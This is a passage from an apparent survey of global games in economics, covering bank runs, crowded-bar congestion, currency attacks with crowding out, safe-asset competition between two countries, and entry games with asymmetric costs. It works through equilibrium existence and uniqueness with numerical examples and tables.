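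A depositor in the example whose signal is exactly at the cutoff of 0.603 still considers every share of withdrawals from 20% to 100% equally likely. With a slightly lower signal, little changes if the depositor has made an error of the first kind. But if the depositor has made the large error, everyone else who has made it sees almost the same signal and is now below the cutoff too. All depositors then withdraw, instead of between 80% and 100% of them, and the average payment from withdrawing drops from 1.12 to 1.00. The depositor therefore gains about 0.03 by waiting, despite having a signal below the cutoff. Since no other cutoff is possible, there is no symmetric threshold equilibrium.

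In their survey, Morris and Shin exclude such cases by assuming a monotone likelihood ratio, which means that a higher signal always makes higher states more likely relative to lower ones. Uniform and normal errors have this property, but the clustered errors do not. They prove that single crossing leaves one symmetric threshold equilibrium if the errors have this property, the prior is flat and payoffs depend on each player's own signal. This result covers the first part of Goldstein and Pauzner's proof. Morris and Shin did not know whether the second part, which excludes equilibria of other shapes, holds for any non-uniform errors.

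They also give a condition under which deletion still works when actions are not complements in some states. It requires actions to be complements at the cutoff state. The bank does not meet this condition because at θ*, as at θ = 0.6 in the table, the incentive to withdraw peaks at 80%.

### Higher promised payments and more runs

A unique equilibrium has a definite probability of a run, which Goldstein and Pauzner use to study the bank's contract. They prove that θ* rises with r₁ if errors are small enough. A higher payment makes withdrawing more attractive and leaves less for those who wait. Each depositor also expects others to withdraw more often. There is one effect in the opposite direction, because a bankrupt bank that pays more per person pays fewer people, but it is weaker than the others. (Morris and Shin's survey has θ* falling as the payment rises, which appears to be a slip.)

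The next table shows how θ* changes with the promised payment in the example. Because θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, each cutoff equals the probability that θ falls below it.

| Promised payment r₁ | Withdrawing is best whatever others do below θ = | Run occurs below θ = | Probability of a panic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1.10 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| 1.25 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
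| 1.40 | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.47 |

The last column gives the probability that patient depositors withdraw only because they expect others to. A bank that promises only the liquidation value never suffers a panic, but it provides no insurance. Goldstein and Pauzner show that risk-averse depositors are better off with a payment above 1, provided early liquidation is efficient only in a small range of states. Raising the payment slightly above 1 brings a large insurance benefit, while the extra runs happen in states where liquidation does little harm. The best payment is still lower than it would be if runs never happened.

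### Fund managers instead of depositors

*Coordination Failures and the Lender of Last Resort* (Rochet and Vives, 2004) avoids this difficulty by having professional fund managers, rather than the depositors themselves, decide whether to withdraw large deposits. A manager receives a benefit B if the bank repays in the end, or if the manager withdraws before the bank fails. Withdrawing lowers the manager's payoff by C, for example because it means admitting a bad investment. The manager therefore withdraws when the probability of failure is above γ = C/B. The manager's position in the queue does not affect this choice. More withdrawals can only make failure more likely, so actions are complements throughout.

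The state θ is the return on the bank's loans. If nobody withdraws early, the bank fails when θ is below a solvency level θₛ. The bank holds cash equal to a share m of its deposits. If withdrawals exceed this cash, it has to sell loans, giving up loans worth 1 + f for every 1 in cash it raises. A bank with θ above (1 + f)θₛ survives even if everyone withdraws, so the model has the upper dominance region that Goldstein and Pauzner had to add to theirs.

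Because of complements, the standard results apply. With a normal prior of precision α and normal errors of precision β, Rochet and Vives prove that the equilibrium is unique if

β ≥ (fαD/I)²/(2π),

where D is the amount due to depositors and I is the amount the bank has lent. As in the game of regime change, α² may not be too large relative to β. With very accurate signals, the uniform belief at the cutoff implies that the bank fails when θ is below

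θ* = θₛ(1 + f × max(1 − γ − m, 0)/(1 − m)).

If f, γ and m are all 0.2, a bank fails unless its return is at least 15% above the solvency level. Banks with returns between θₛ and θ* are solvent but can't raise enough cash, and Rochet and Vives use this result to defend the old doctrine that a central bank should lend to such banks. Holding more cash also protects them. By the formula, if m reaches 1 − γ, which is 0.8 here, only insolvent banks fail.

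Rochet and Vives considered modelling the investors directly, but thought this would complicate the analysis without any benefit for their purposes. Kashyap, Tsomocos and Vardoulakis (2024), in *Optimal Bank Regulation in the Presence of Credit and Run Risk*, object that this shortcut fixes the managers' payoffs from outside, so the interest rate on deposits does not directly affect the incentive to run. The effect of r₁ in the table above depends on that direct link between the deposit rate and the incentive to run.

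### Later models of runs

Kashyap and colleagues still let depositors decide for themselves, and they also drop the assumption that a better state always makes waiting more attractive. In their model, the state is the amount the bank can recover by calling in its loans early. If the bank can pay everyone in the queue, a higher amount encourages depositors to wait. If it can't, a higher amount means that more people in the queue get paid, so withdrawing becomes more attractive. They prove that the threshold is still unique, and the proof requires only that a better state favours waiting at possible thresholds.

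The method is still in common use. *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure* (2026) applies it to banks that can suspend payments when their cash runs out. As the noise vanishes, a panic brings the bank down whenever θ is below a single threshold, which rises with the share of the bank's value that receivership destroys. Banks above the threshold survive, including some that could suffer a self-fulfilling run if θ were common knowledge.

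*Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026), which simulates depositors with language models, accepts that global games give a definite probability of a run, but objects that this precision comes from assumptions about information that are hard to measure or test, especially when depositors learn from each other through social networks. The objection is more serious for Goldstein and Pauzner's model than for Rochet and Vives's, because Goldstein and Pauzner's depositors queue to withdraw, and the proof for that case depends on the distribution of the errors in depositors' signals.

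## Congestion, where participation first helps and then hurts, 2003 to 2019

In a bank run, withdrawing stays worthwhile even when everyone does it. In other situations, participating becomes harmful when too many others join. A few firms entering a new market may attract customers for each other, but if too many enter, each would have been better off staying out. Karp and colleagues analysed this case in 2003 with a model of a crowded bar.

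### The bar

Each member of a large population decides whether to go to the bar. Staying home yields 0, and going yields θ + f(l), where θ is the quality of the music and l is the share of the population who go. The function f starts at f(0) = 0 and rises to a single peak. In the main example, f(l) = l − bl², where b measures how much crowding hurts. If b is at most 1/2, f never falls, so actions are complements throughout. If b is larger, extra visitors improve the bar only until the share reaches 1/(2b).

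Suppose that b = 0.9 and everyone knows that θ = −0.15. A lone visitor gets −0.15. If half the population goes, each visitor gets 0.125, but if everyone goes, each gets −0.05. There are three equilibria. In one nobody goes, and in the other two 18% or 93% go, which are the shares at which the payoff from going is zero. The equilibrium at 18% is unstable, because a few extra visitors would make the bar more attractive and draw in others. The equilibrium at 93% is stable, as in the entry game, because extra visitors make the bar less attractive and attendance falls back. In this equilibrium, attendance rises with the quality of the music until everyone goes.

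Each player now sees only a private signal, drawn uniformly from the interval between θ − ε and θ + ε, and has a flat prior on θ. Better music still makes the bar more attractive, so one might expect players to go when their signals are high enough.

### When a threshold strategy is an equilibrium

A player at a common cutoff still has a uniform belief over participation, so the only possible cutoff is, as under complements,

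x* = −∫₀¹ f(l) dl,

which is b/3 − 1/2 in the example. This makes the player at the cutoff indifferent, but players above it must also want to go, and players below it must want to stay home.

Consider a player whose signal is x* + 2εz, for some z between 0 and 1. The states this player thinks possible are 2εz higher than those of a player at the cutoff. The shift removes the states in which fewer than a share z go, and adds states in which everyone goes. The player at the cutoff expects a payoff of zero, so the player with the higher signal expects

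2εz − ∫₀ᶻ f(l) dl + zf(1).

The first term is the benefit of better music. The other two are the effect of replacing the emptiest bars with a full one. Players above the cutoff are willing to go if, for every z above 0 and up to 1,

2ε ≥ (1/z)∫₀ᶻ f(l) dl − f(1).

Checking z up to 1 is enough. A player with a signal above 1 is certain the bar will be full, so the payoff can only rise with the signal.

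For a player whose signal is 2εz below the cutoff, the shift replaces the fullest bars with an empty one. This player expects

−2εz − ∫ f(l) dl,

where the integral runs from 1 − z to 1, and is willing to stay home if

2ε ≥ −(1/z)∫ f(l) dl,

with the same limits. When f has a single peak, this condition holds whenever the condition above the cutoff does. For z close to 0, the condition above the cutoff requires 2ε to be at least −f(1), and f is never lower than the smaller of 0 and f(1). So only players above the cutoff can upset the equilibrium, and they do so by staying home.

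As ε goes to zero, the better music stops mattering, and the condition depends only on how a full bar compares with emptier ones. If f has a single peak, the condition holds exactly when f(1) is at least the average of f over all shares. In the example, this means 1 − b ≥ 1/2 − b/3, or b ≤ 0.75. (The worked example in the 2003 paper omits the term −f(1) from one of its two expressions but reaches the correct limit.) Crowding starts at b = 0.5, so a threshold equilibrium can exist with vanishing noise even when there is some crowding.

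At b = 0.9, the cutoff is −0.2. Suppose that everyone uses it and that ε = 0.01. A player who sees −0.15 is certain that all the others have signals above −0.2, so she expects a full bar and a payoff of −0.05 from going. Everyone with a signal between about −0.194 and −0.1 also expects to lose by going. Players with signals between −0.2 and −0.194 still want to go. Compared with a player at the cutoff, they give less weight to an almost empty bar and more to a full one, and at b = 0.9 a full bar is better than an empty one.

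More noise can restore the equilibrium. When b is above 0.75, the condition is hardest to meet at z = 3/(4b), which gives

ε ≥ 3/(32b) − (1 − b)/2.

| Crowding b | Value of f in a full bar | Cutoff x* | Smallest ε that allows a threshold equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.33 | Any |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 | Any |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.23 | 0.017 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.054 |
| 1.00 | 0 | −0.17 | 0.094 |
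| 1.20 | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0.178 |

Karp and colleagues explain the role of noise by separating two effects of a higher state. Its direct effect on the payoff does not depend on ε. Its indirect effect comes through attendance, which rises by 1/(2ε) for each unit of θ near the cutoff. When signals are accurate, a tiny improvement in the music fills the bar, so the indirect effect dominates. If crowding shrinks with the noise, so that f(l) = ε(l − bl²), the threshold equilibrium exists at every ε as long as b is below about 2.94.

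When ε falls, players learn more about θ and their signals also become more alike. Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar (2026) isolate the second change in *Similarity of Information in Games*. They hold the distribution of each player's signals fixed and call information more similar if each player, whatever their own signal, thinks it more likely that another player has seen the same one. Greater similarity expands the set of symmetric pure-strategy equilibria in a broad class of coordination games and shrinks it in congestion games.

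For example, suppose that two firms each enter a market only when they have a high value for it, 0.7, and that a rival's entry lowers a firm's payoff by 1. If a high-value firm thinks its rival also has the high value with probability 60%, it expects to gain 0.1 by entering. If the probability rises to 80%, it expects to lose 0.1, so the firms can no longer both follow this rule. In a coordination game, the same change makes each player more willing to follow a common rule.

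Similarity in this sense is different from correlation. Basak and colleagues give an example of a bank run with three possible signals, in which higher correlation makes the largest possible run smaller. The extra correlation comes partly from cases where one depositor has a middling signal and the other a good one, so a depositor with a middling signal thinks the other is less likely to run.

### Why bank runs escape

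In Goldstein and Pauzner's bank-run model, the incentive to withdraw also weakens after a peak, but a threshold equilibrium exists however small the noise is. The difference is that the incentive never becomes negative again after the peak, so the payoff has the single-crossing property.

In the bar with b = 0.9 and θ = −0.15, the payoff from going changes from negative to positive at 18% attendance and back to negative at 93%. Players with good signals expect attendance to be above 93%, where the payoff from going is negative.

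The same distinction explains the limit of 0.75. At b = 0.7, the cutoff is −0.267 and a full bar adds 0.3, so crowding lowers the payoff of a player near the cutoff but still leaves a gain of 0.033 when everyone goes. At b = 0.9, a player near the cutoff loses 0.1 in a full bar. At b = 0.75, a player at the cutoff gets a payoff of zero in a full bar. With vanishing noise, then, the bar has a threshold equilibrium exactly when the payoff at the cutoff state does not become negative again as the bar fills.

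### Islands and mixed strategies

When the threshold strategy fails, players with better signals must sometimes be less likely to go. Karp and colleagues first consider symmetric equilibria without randomisation. They call an interval of signals at which everyone goes an "island" if a gap separates it from the higher signals at which everyone goes again. They prove that islands cannot be long or isolated.

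On an island longer than 4ε, a player near the middle would be certain that everyone else was going. If that player's signal were below −f(1), the player would stay home, because a full bar would not be worth visiting. Nor can an island be more than 2ε from all other signals at which people go. Players at its two ends would have mirror-image views of who else was going, so they would expect the same benefit from company. But the player at the upper end would expect better music, so they couldn't both be indifferent.

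With small ε, such an equilibrium would require players to switch between going and staying home many times as the signal improves. At ε = 0.01, a player might go at one signal, stay home at another 0.03 higher, and go again a little above that. Karp and colleagues call this behaviour erratic.

With private signals, there is no equilibrium in which people randomise with a probability of going that rises steadily from 0 to 1 over an interval of signals. When θ is common knowledge, by contrast, the stable equilibrium at b = 0.9 and θ = −0.15 can arise if each person goes with probability 93%, and this probability rises with θ.

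To see why, write l(θ) for attendance in state θ. A player who randomises must be indifferent, and must remain so if the signal x rises slightly. The higher signal adds a state at x + ε and drops one at x − ε, so the added crowding has to cancel the better music:

f(l(x + ε)) − f(l(x − ε)) = −2ε.

At the lowest signal x where players randomise, nobody goes to the bar in state x − ε, so f must equal −2ε in state x + ε. This is impossible if f(1) is zero or positive, because f is then never negative. If f(1) is negative, the bar must be so crowded in state x + ε that extra visitors make it worse.

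If x rises a little, attendance at x − ε rises above zero, which makes f positive there. Then f must also rise at x + ε to keep the difference at −2ε, and in a crowded bar this requires fewer visitors. Attendance therefore falls as the music improves, which can't happen if the probability of going always rises with the signal. The proof assumes that this probability has only finitely many jumps.

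Karp and colleagues also searched for equilibria by computer. They used 50 to 60 equally likely states and mostly assumed that a player sees either the true state or one of its immediate neighbours. For b up to 0.75, they found only the threshold equilibrium. Slightly above 0.75, they found a single island. Just below 0.83, mixed equilibria appeared alongside it, and above 0.83 they found only mixed equilibria, often several for the same b. The probability of going was not monotone in any of these. In some, nobody went at certain ranges of signals, while in others the probability rose and fell without reaching zero.

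The limit of 0.75 agrees with the theory, but 0.83 might not be the limit with a continuous state. One search method started from the threshold strategy and repeatedly computed best replies. It either settled quickly on an island or had still not settled after hundreds of thousands of rounds. Failure to settle does not prove that no equilibrium without randomisation exists. The results do suggest that equilibrium is not unique when crowding is severe, which Karp and colleagues also expected but did not prove.

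### The dispute over existence

The conclusion that players must behave non-monotonically when the threshold fails assumes that the game has an equilibrium. In their 2007 journal article, Karp and colleagues used Glicksberg's fixed-point theorem to try to prove that one exists. The theorem requires each player's set of strategies to be compact, which here means that every infinite sequence of strategies has a subsequence that converges to a strategy in the set.

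Whether a sequence of strategies converges depends on how one measures the distance between them. Karp and colleagues used the largest difference, over all signals, in the probability of going. They knew that the set was compact under a weaker notion of closeness and inferred that it was also compact under this stronger one.

In a 2015 comment, Hoffmann and Sabarwal pointed out that the inference is backwards, because a stricter notion of closeness makes convergence harder. They also proved that the set is not compact. Threshold strategies show why. Any two with different cutoffs are at distance 1, since at signals between the cutoffs one strategy has the player certainly go and the other has the player certainly stay home. An infinite sequence of distinct threshold strategies therefore has no convergent subsequence.

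The comment identified a gap in the proof but did not present a bar game that lacks an equilibrium. The 2003 working paper had relied on a different theorem, by Kim and Yannelis, which allows an infinite population. The comment does not discuss that theorem.

Hoffmann and Sabarwal (2017), in *Equilibrium Existence in Global Games With General Payoff Structures*, proved that an equilibrium exists in global games with any pattern of complements and substitutes. Players' signals in these games are correlated because they all depend on the same state. To deal with this, they showed that any set of signal combinations that would have probability zero if signals were independent also has probability zero in a global game. Their theorem covers a version of the bar with finitely many customers, but not the infinite population of the original model.

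### Crowding out in currency attacks

One can also prove existence by constructing an equilibrium, as Bunsupha and Ahuja (2018) did in *Competing to Coordinate* for a currency attack in which speculators reduce each other's profits. A speculator sells the currency at the pegged price of 1 and must buy it back later. If many speculators buy it back at once, they push up the price.

The peg falls if the share of attackers, l, is at least θ. A successful attacker earns 1 − d(l) − t, where d(l) is the price of buying back the currency and t is the cost of attacking. An unsuccessful attacker loses t. Extra attackers help each other until there are enough to bring down the peg, and beyond that point they compete. The largest share of attackers at which a successful attack at least breaks even is ρ.

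If a successful attack is profitable even when everyone joins, ρ is 1. Bunsupha and Ahuja prove that the game then has exactly one equilibrium, in which speculators attack when their signals are below a cutoff. They assume uniform errors and a flat prior, as in the bar example.

If ρ is below 1, attacking is no longer dominant even at very low θ. An attacker profits if nobody else attacks and loses money if everyone does, so speculators face the same problem as firms in the entry game. Iterated deletion can begin only from the high states, where attacking is never profitable. No pure strategy that switches between actions a finite number of times is an equilibrium, and this rules out threshold strategies.

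Bunsupha and Ahuja construct an equilibrium in which players' strategy switches between attacking and not attacking infinitely often as the signal varies. Nobody attacks above a cutoff signal. Below it, signal intervals of length 2ερ, where everyone attacks, alternate with intervals of length 2ε(1 − ρ), where nobody does. In any state well below the cutoff, players' signals cover an interval of length 2ε, so the proportion who attack is always ρ.

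Suppose that d(l) = 0.70 + 0.25l and t = 0.10. A successful attack earns 0.20 − 0.25l, so ρ = 0.8. If ε = 0.05, speculators attack at signals between about 0.206 and 0.286, hold back between 0.186 and 0.206, attack again between 0.106 and 0.186, and so on. At low signals, each speculator knows that the peg will fall and that 80% of speculators will attack, so attacking earns exactly zero. Speculators are therefore indifferent between attacking and holding back, and willing to follow the pattern.

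The total attack is much smoother than individual behaviour. It stays at 80% in weak economies and then falls steadily to zero as θ rises. The peg falls when θ is at or below θ̂, which solves

∫ (1 − d(l) − t) dl = tθ̂,

where the integral runs from θ̂ to ρ. This is the familiar calculation with a uniform belief over participation, except that the belief now covers shares from 0 to ρ instead of 0 to 1. The speculator at the top signal also thinks there is some chance that the share is exactly ρ, but attacking then earns nothing and so does not affect the calculation.

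In the example, θ̂ is about 0.31, whatever the size of ε. It would be 0.55 if the price of buying back rose by only 0.10 in a full attack, and 0.67 if the price did not rise at all. Competition between speculators therefore protects the peg. A currency that would lose only 20% of its value, but whose price does not respond to the speculators' purchases, has a θ̂ of 0.50, so it is more vulnerable than the currency in the example, which could lose up to 30%.

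As ε shrinks, the intervals become shorter, and in the limit each speculator attacks with probability ρ when θ is below θ̂ and never attacks when it is above. This limit is a monotone mixed strategy, even though no monotone strategy is an equilibrium with any positive noise. Under common knowledge there are several equilibria for intermediate θ, and vanishing noise selects one of them on each side of θ̂.

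This selection is weaker than the one under complements. Bunsupha and Ahuja prove that their equilibrium is the only one in which the total attack is monotone in θ, but when ρ is below 1 they do not rule out non-monotone equilibria. Their construction also relies on the fact that, once the peg is sure to fall, a speculator's profit depends only on how many others attack, so a constant share attacking keeps everyone indifferent over a wide range of states. The bar lacks this feature because better music keeps raising the payoff, so attendance would have to keep changing to offset it.

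Crowding out can also reverse the effect of policy. A quota on how many speculators may attack normally protects a peg, because it limits the pressure on the central bank. Bunsupha and Ahuja find that when crowding is severe, a quota can make the peg more likely to fall, because it also limits competition among attackers and so makes selling more attractive. The result depends on the size of the quota and the strength of the crowding.

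### Two countries competing to issue safe debt

*A Model of Safe Asset Determination* (He, Krishnamurthy and Milbradt, 2017; journal version 2019) gives a case where a threshold equilibrium exists with vanishing noise but is not the only equilibrium. In the model, investors must put all their savings into the bonds of two countries, one with a debt of size 1 and the other with a smaller debt of size s. Each country needs to sell new bonds to repay old ones, and defaults if investors buy too few. Until a country has sold enough bonds to avoid default, investors' purchases of its bonds are complements. Beyond that point they are substitutes, because more demand raises the price of the bonds and lowers their return.

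Investors receive private signals about the relative strength of the larger country, δ. A higher δ reduces the amount the larger country needs to raise per unit of debt and increases it for the smaller country. The general state of the world economy is public information. The variable z is the natural logarithm of the ratio of total savings to the amount the larger country would need if δ were zero. At z = 1, savings are about 2.7 times that amount.

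Suppose z = 1, s = 0.25 and δ = −0.2, so the larger country is somewhat weaker. Returns in the table are relative to the return on the larger country's bonds when everyone buys them.

| Share of savings in the larger country | Return on its bonds | Return on the smaller country's bonds | Better investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0.36 | Smaller country |
| 50% | 2.00 | 0.50 | Larger country |
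| 80% | 1.25 | 1.25 | Equal |
| 85% | 1.18 | 1.67 | Smaller country |
| 95% | 1.05 | 0 | Larger country |

The larger country defaults if it attracts less than 45% of savings, and the smaller one defaults if the larger one attracts more than about 92%. The advantage of buying the larger country's bonds therefore changes sign three times. This is why He and colleagues regard the substitution effect as stronger in their model than in Goldstein and Pauzner's. But when everyone buys the same bonds, the other country defaults, so it is still best to follow the crowd, unlike in the packed bar.

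A threshold equilibrium therefore exists. With vanishing noise, everyone buys the larger country's bonds if δ is above

δ* = (−(1 − s)z − s ln s)/(1 + s),

and the smaller country's bonds otherwise. At z = 1 and s = 0.25, δ* is about −0.32. The larger country survives even if it needs up to 1.9 times as much money per unit of debt as the smaller one, because its large bond market can absorb investors' savings without pushing returns down as far. If savings are scarce, with z = 0.2, the cutoff rises to 0.16, and the larger country survives only if it is the stronger of the two. Investors then worry that it will not find enough buyers.

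He et al. prove that this is the only equilibrium in monotone strategies, where an investor with a higher signal never invests less in the larger country. In every state, one of the two countries defaults.

They then construct another equilibrium in which investors alternate between the two countries over a range of signals, as speculators do in Bunsupha and Ahuja's model. At s = 0.25, the alternation keeps 80% of savings in the larger country, so returns are equal and both countries survive. With z = 1, both survive when δ is between about −0.37 and −0.12, and otherwise only one does. This range of δ shrinks as savings become scarcer, and by the formula it disappears when z is below about 0.87.

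With the same payoffs and tiny errors, the smaller country can therefore default in one equilibrium and survive in the other at a state such as δ = −0.2. Private signals still select a single outcome if investors use monotone strategies, but the payoffs do not require investors to use them. He and colleagues suggest that the equilibrium with two safe countries is economically plausible when savings are abundant.

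Threshold strategies fail if a defaulting country still repays part of its debt. If nobody bought its bonds, their price would be close to zero and a single buyer would earn a very high return. So in equilibrium some investors buy them even when they are almost certain the country will default. If the smaller country has a quarter of the larger one's debt and repays 20% of it after defaulting, about 5% of all savings go into its bonds.

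## Substitutes with unequal payoffs, 2003 to 2021

The bar and the currency attack involve large populations of identical players, so the payoffs give no basis for deciding who should act and who should hold back. In games with a few players whose payoffs differ, private signals can determine who acts. This section uses the entry game to show how, starting with the case of two identical firms.

### Two identical firms

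As before, each firm earns θ if it enters alone and θ − c if both enter, the errors are normal with standard deviation σ, and the prior is flat. If the rival enters above a cutoff k, a firm that sees x and enters expects to gain

x − cΦ((x − k)/(√2σ)).

If both firms use the same cutoff, it must be c/2. As in the large population, this is an equilibrium only if the gain rises with the signal at c/2. The expected loss from crowding rises at a rate of c/(2σ√π) there. When σ is below about 0.28c, this rate is above 1, so the gain falls as the signal rises and the common cutoff is not an equilibrium.

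Two firms can also use different cutoffs. If firm 1 enters above k₁ and firm 2 above k₂, both are indifferent at their cutoffs when

k₁ = cΦ((k₁ − k₂)/(√2σ)) and k₂ = cΦ((k₂ − k₁)/(√2σ)).

The two probabilities add up to 1, so the cutoffs add up to c. The table gives the solutions for c = 1.

| Signal error σ | Common cutoff | Unequal cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.50 | None |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.19 and 0.81 |
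| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.06 and 0.94 |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.01 and 0.99 |
| 0.20 | None | 0.00 and 1.00 |

Either firm can have the lower cutoff, so each pair in the last column represents two equilibria. With accurate signals, one firm enters at almost every θ between 0 and 1 and the other almost never does. These are the same two equilibria as when θ is common knowledge, and both remain as the noise vanishes.

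### A small extra cost for one firm

Now suppose that firm 2 pays an extra cost δ < c to enter, and that both firms know this. If θ is common knowledge and lies between δ and c, there are still two strict equilibria, each with a different firm entering alone.

Consider the equilibrium in which firm 1 enters. Firm 1 is willing to enter if it thinks firm 2 will stay out with probability at least p₁ = 1 − θ/c. Firm 2 is willing to stay out if it thinks firm 1 will enter with probability at least p₂ = (θ − δ)/c. The sum is

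p₁ + p₂ = 1 − δ/c,

which is below 1 for any positive δ. This equilibrium is therefore risk dominant at every θ in the range. When θ rises above c, firm 1 enters whatever firm 2 does, and firm 2 still prefers to stay out until θ reaches c + δ. That gives the 1993 theorem the dominance region it needs. If the errors are small enough, repeated deletion of dominated strategies leaves only the outcome in which firm 1 enters and firm 2 stays out.

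In the limit, only the sign of δ matters. An extra cost of one cent for firm 2 gives firm 1 the whole market between δ and c, and moving that cost to firm 1 gives the market to firm 2.

To see why the reverse assignment fails, let c = 1 and δ = 0.1. In that assignment, firm 2 enters at signals above 0.1, and firm 1 enters only at signals above 1. But at signals between 0 and 0.1, firm 1 is almost sure that the extra cost will keep firm 2 out, so its best reply is to enter there rather than wait for a signal of 1.

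This small range of entry then spreads. With σ = 0.01, firm 1 gains by entering at signals from 0 to 0.080, even if firm 2 enters at every signal above 0.1. Because firm 1 enters at signals just below 0.1, firm 2 does best to stay out up to 0.112. That makes entry safe for firm 1 up to 0.093, which keeps firm 2 out up to 0.122. In the middle of the range, each further round moves these limits by only about 0.004, but they never stop moving, because p₁ + p₂ is below 1. A similar process works downwards from signals just above 1, where firm 1 enters in any case and firm 2 can't cover its cost.

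The next table shows the threshold equilibria for c = 1 and δ = 0.1 at several noise levels, with firm 1's cutoffs first.

| Signal error σ | Firm 1 enters more readily | Firm 2 enters more readily |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.21 and 0.89 | None |
| 0.20 | 0.00 and 1.10 | 1.00 and 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.00 and 1.10 | 1.00 and 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.00 and 1.10 | None |

When signals are poor, there is one equilibrium because the firms know too little about each other to divide the market sharply, though an extra cost of 0.1 still moves their cutoffs 0.67 apart. As signals improve and σ falls to about 0.42, the reverse assignment also becomes an equilibrium. It disappears only when σ falls below about 0.028, or below about 0.002 if the extra cost is 0.01. A firm with a slight advantage can therefore be sure of getting the market only if both firms observe θ with errors well below the size of that advantage.

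### Why three firms are harder than two

Some of this depends on having two players. In the two-firm entry game, reversing the labels of one firm's actions gives a game of complements, so a unique equilibrium implies dominance solvability, even with private signals.

With three firms that all compete with each other, relabelling fails, because every pair of rivals would need exactly one firm with reversed labels.

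Neary (2026), in *When are complements and substitutes dual?*, studies games on networks, where a link joins two players if either one's action affects the other's incentives. He shows that relabelling actions can turn substitutes into complements exactly when the network is bipartite, meaning that the players form two groups and every link runs between the groups. Four cafés around a square, each competing only with its two neighbours, meet this condition, so reversing the labels of every second café works. Five cafés in a ring do not, because reversed and unreversed labels cannot alternate around an odd number of cafés. The theorem allows almost any payoffs, and Neary notes that it extends to more than two actions if each player's actions have a natural order.

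Relabelling actions doesn't change payoffs, so the relabelled game has the same equilibria under other names. Games of complements always have an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, and so do games of substitutes on bipartite networks. Neary proves that on any other network, some game of substitutes has no such equilibrium. An example that follows the proof's construction has three firms in a circle. Each firm earns 1.5 if it enters alone, but this payoff falls by 2 if the firm on its left enters and by 1 if the firm on its right does. Each firm therefore wants to do the opposite of the firm on its left. Three firms in a circle can't all do this, so the game has no equilibrium without randomisation.

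This problem does not arise in the ordinary entry game, where every rival that enters lowers a firm's profit by the same amount. If θ is known, there is an equilibrium in which firms enter in order of cost, lowest first, until the next one would lose money. But there are usually other equilibria. Suppose each firm loses 1 for every rival that enters, and that firms 1, 2 and 3 have entry costs of 0, 0.1 and 0.2. At θ = 0.5, any one of the three can enter alone in equilibrium, and at θ = 1.5, any two can enter together.

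There is probably no general rule that substitutes produce fewer equilibria than complements. *Embedding games with strategic complements into games with strategic substitutes* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2018) showed that each game in a wide class of games of complements can be embedded in a larger game of substitutes. Removing the added players from the larger game's equilibria gives the equilibria of the original game. For example, suppose each player in the investment game has a shadow, an added player who always wants to do the opposite, and the original players respond to each other's shadows rather than to each other. A player then invests more readily when the other's shadow does not invest, so all the direct effects are those of substitutes, but the original players still face the same choice between two equilibria.

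### An ordered equilibrium for any number of players

In the working paper *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Substitutes*, Harrison (2003) avoided the problem by dropping the assumption that players have the same dominance regions. Instead, players can be ordered so that their dominance regions differ but each overlaps the next. Every such game with two actions has a unique equilibrium, whatever the number of players.

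Harrison and Pedro Jara-Moroni published a version of the theorem in 2021. As the noise vanishes, private signals select one equilibrium, in which each player uses a threshold strategy with a different cutoff. The differences in payoffs, which are commonly known according to an earlier abstract of the article, determine the order of the cutoffs. According to Hoffmann and Sabarwal, the result also requires that payoffs depend on how many others act, not on who they are, and that a higher state makes acting more attractive to every player.

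The three firms with costs of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 show why the cutoffs must follow the order of costs. With tiny errors, firm 1 enters above 0, firm 2 above 1.1 and firm 3 above 2.2. Each firm's cutoff is its cost plus the loss from the rivals already in the market. When firm 2 enters at θ = 1.1, firm 1's profit drops from 1.1 to 0.1, which is the difference between the two firms' costs. Firm 1 has no reason to leave because its profit is still positive.

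If firm 2 entered first, at 0.1, firm 1 would follow at 1.0. Firm 2's profit would then drop from 0.9 to −0.1, so it would want to leave until θ reached 1.1, which a threshold strategy does not allow. The same happens whenever a firm with a higher cost enters just before one with a lower cost. Two cutoffs can't be almost equal either, because a slightly higher signal would then bring in a rival and make entry less attractive, as with two identical firms. When errors are small, only the cutoffs that rise with cost remain.

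This argument covers only threshold strategies. Harrison's uniqueness claim is broader, but it still concerns only equilibria and does not imply that firms could find the equilibrium by deleting dominated strategies. Harrison and Jara-Moroni considered the equilibrium "less appealing" without a proof of this, and their 2015 paper addressed the problem for three players.

### How far deletion gets with three firms

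In the linear example, we can calculate how far deletion gets. Firm 1's cost remains 0, and the costs of firms 2 and 3 are δ₂ and δ₃. At θ just above 0, firms 2 and 3 stay out because they can't cover their costs, so firm 1 enters. Suppose deletion has established this pattern up to some edge, which may differ slightly between firms.

Firm 1, at its own edge, must now allow for the possibility that both rivals enter at all signals beyond theirs. Let q₂ and q₃ be the probabilities it gives to firm 2 and firm 3 having such signals. By Carlsson and van Damme's relation between beliefs, firm 2 at its own edge gives the same probability q₂ to firm 1 being inside the settled region, and likewise for firm 3 and q₃. Firm 2 must also allow for the possibility that nobody enters beyond the edge, since that would be the best reason to enter. Deletion stops when all three firms are indifferent:

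- Firm 1: θ = c(q₂ + q₃)
- Firm 2: θ − δ₂ = cq₂
- Firm 3: θ − δ₃ = cq₃

Adding the last two equations and using the first gives θ = δ₂ + δ₃. With costs of 0.1 and 0.2, deletion from below therefore cannot go past θ = 0.3, although it ran to completion with two firms.

Deletion from above starts where firms 1 and 2 enter whatever the others do, and a similar calculation shows that it stops at 2c − (δ₃ − δ₂). The table applies both formulas for c = 1 and vanishing noise.

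| Cost of firm 2 | Cost of firm 3 | Deletion settles play below | Deletion settles play above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

Between the two limits, every firm may enter or stay out. The gap closes only when δ₃ reaches c, at which point firm 3 would earn no more alone than firm 1 earns with one rival.

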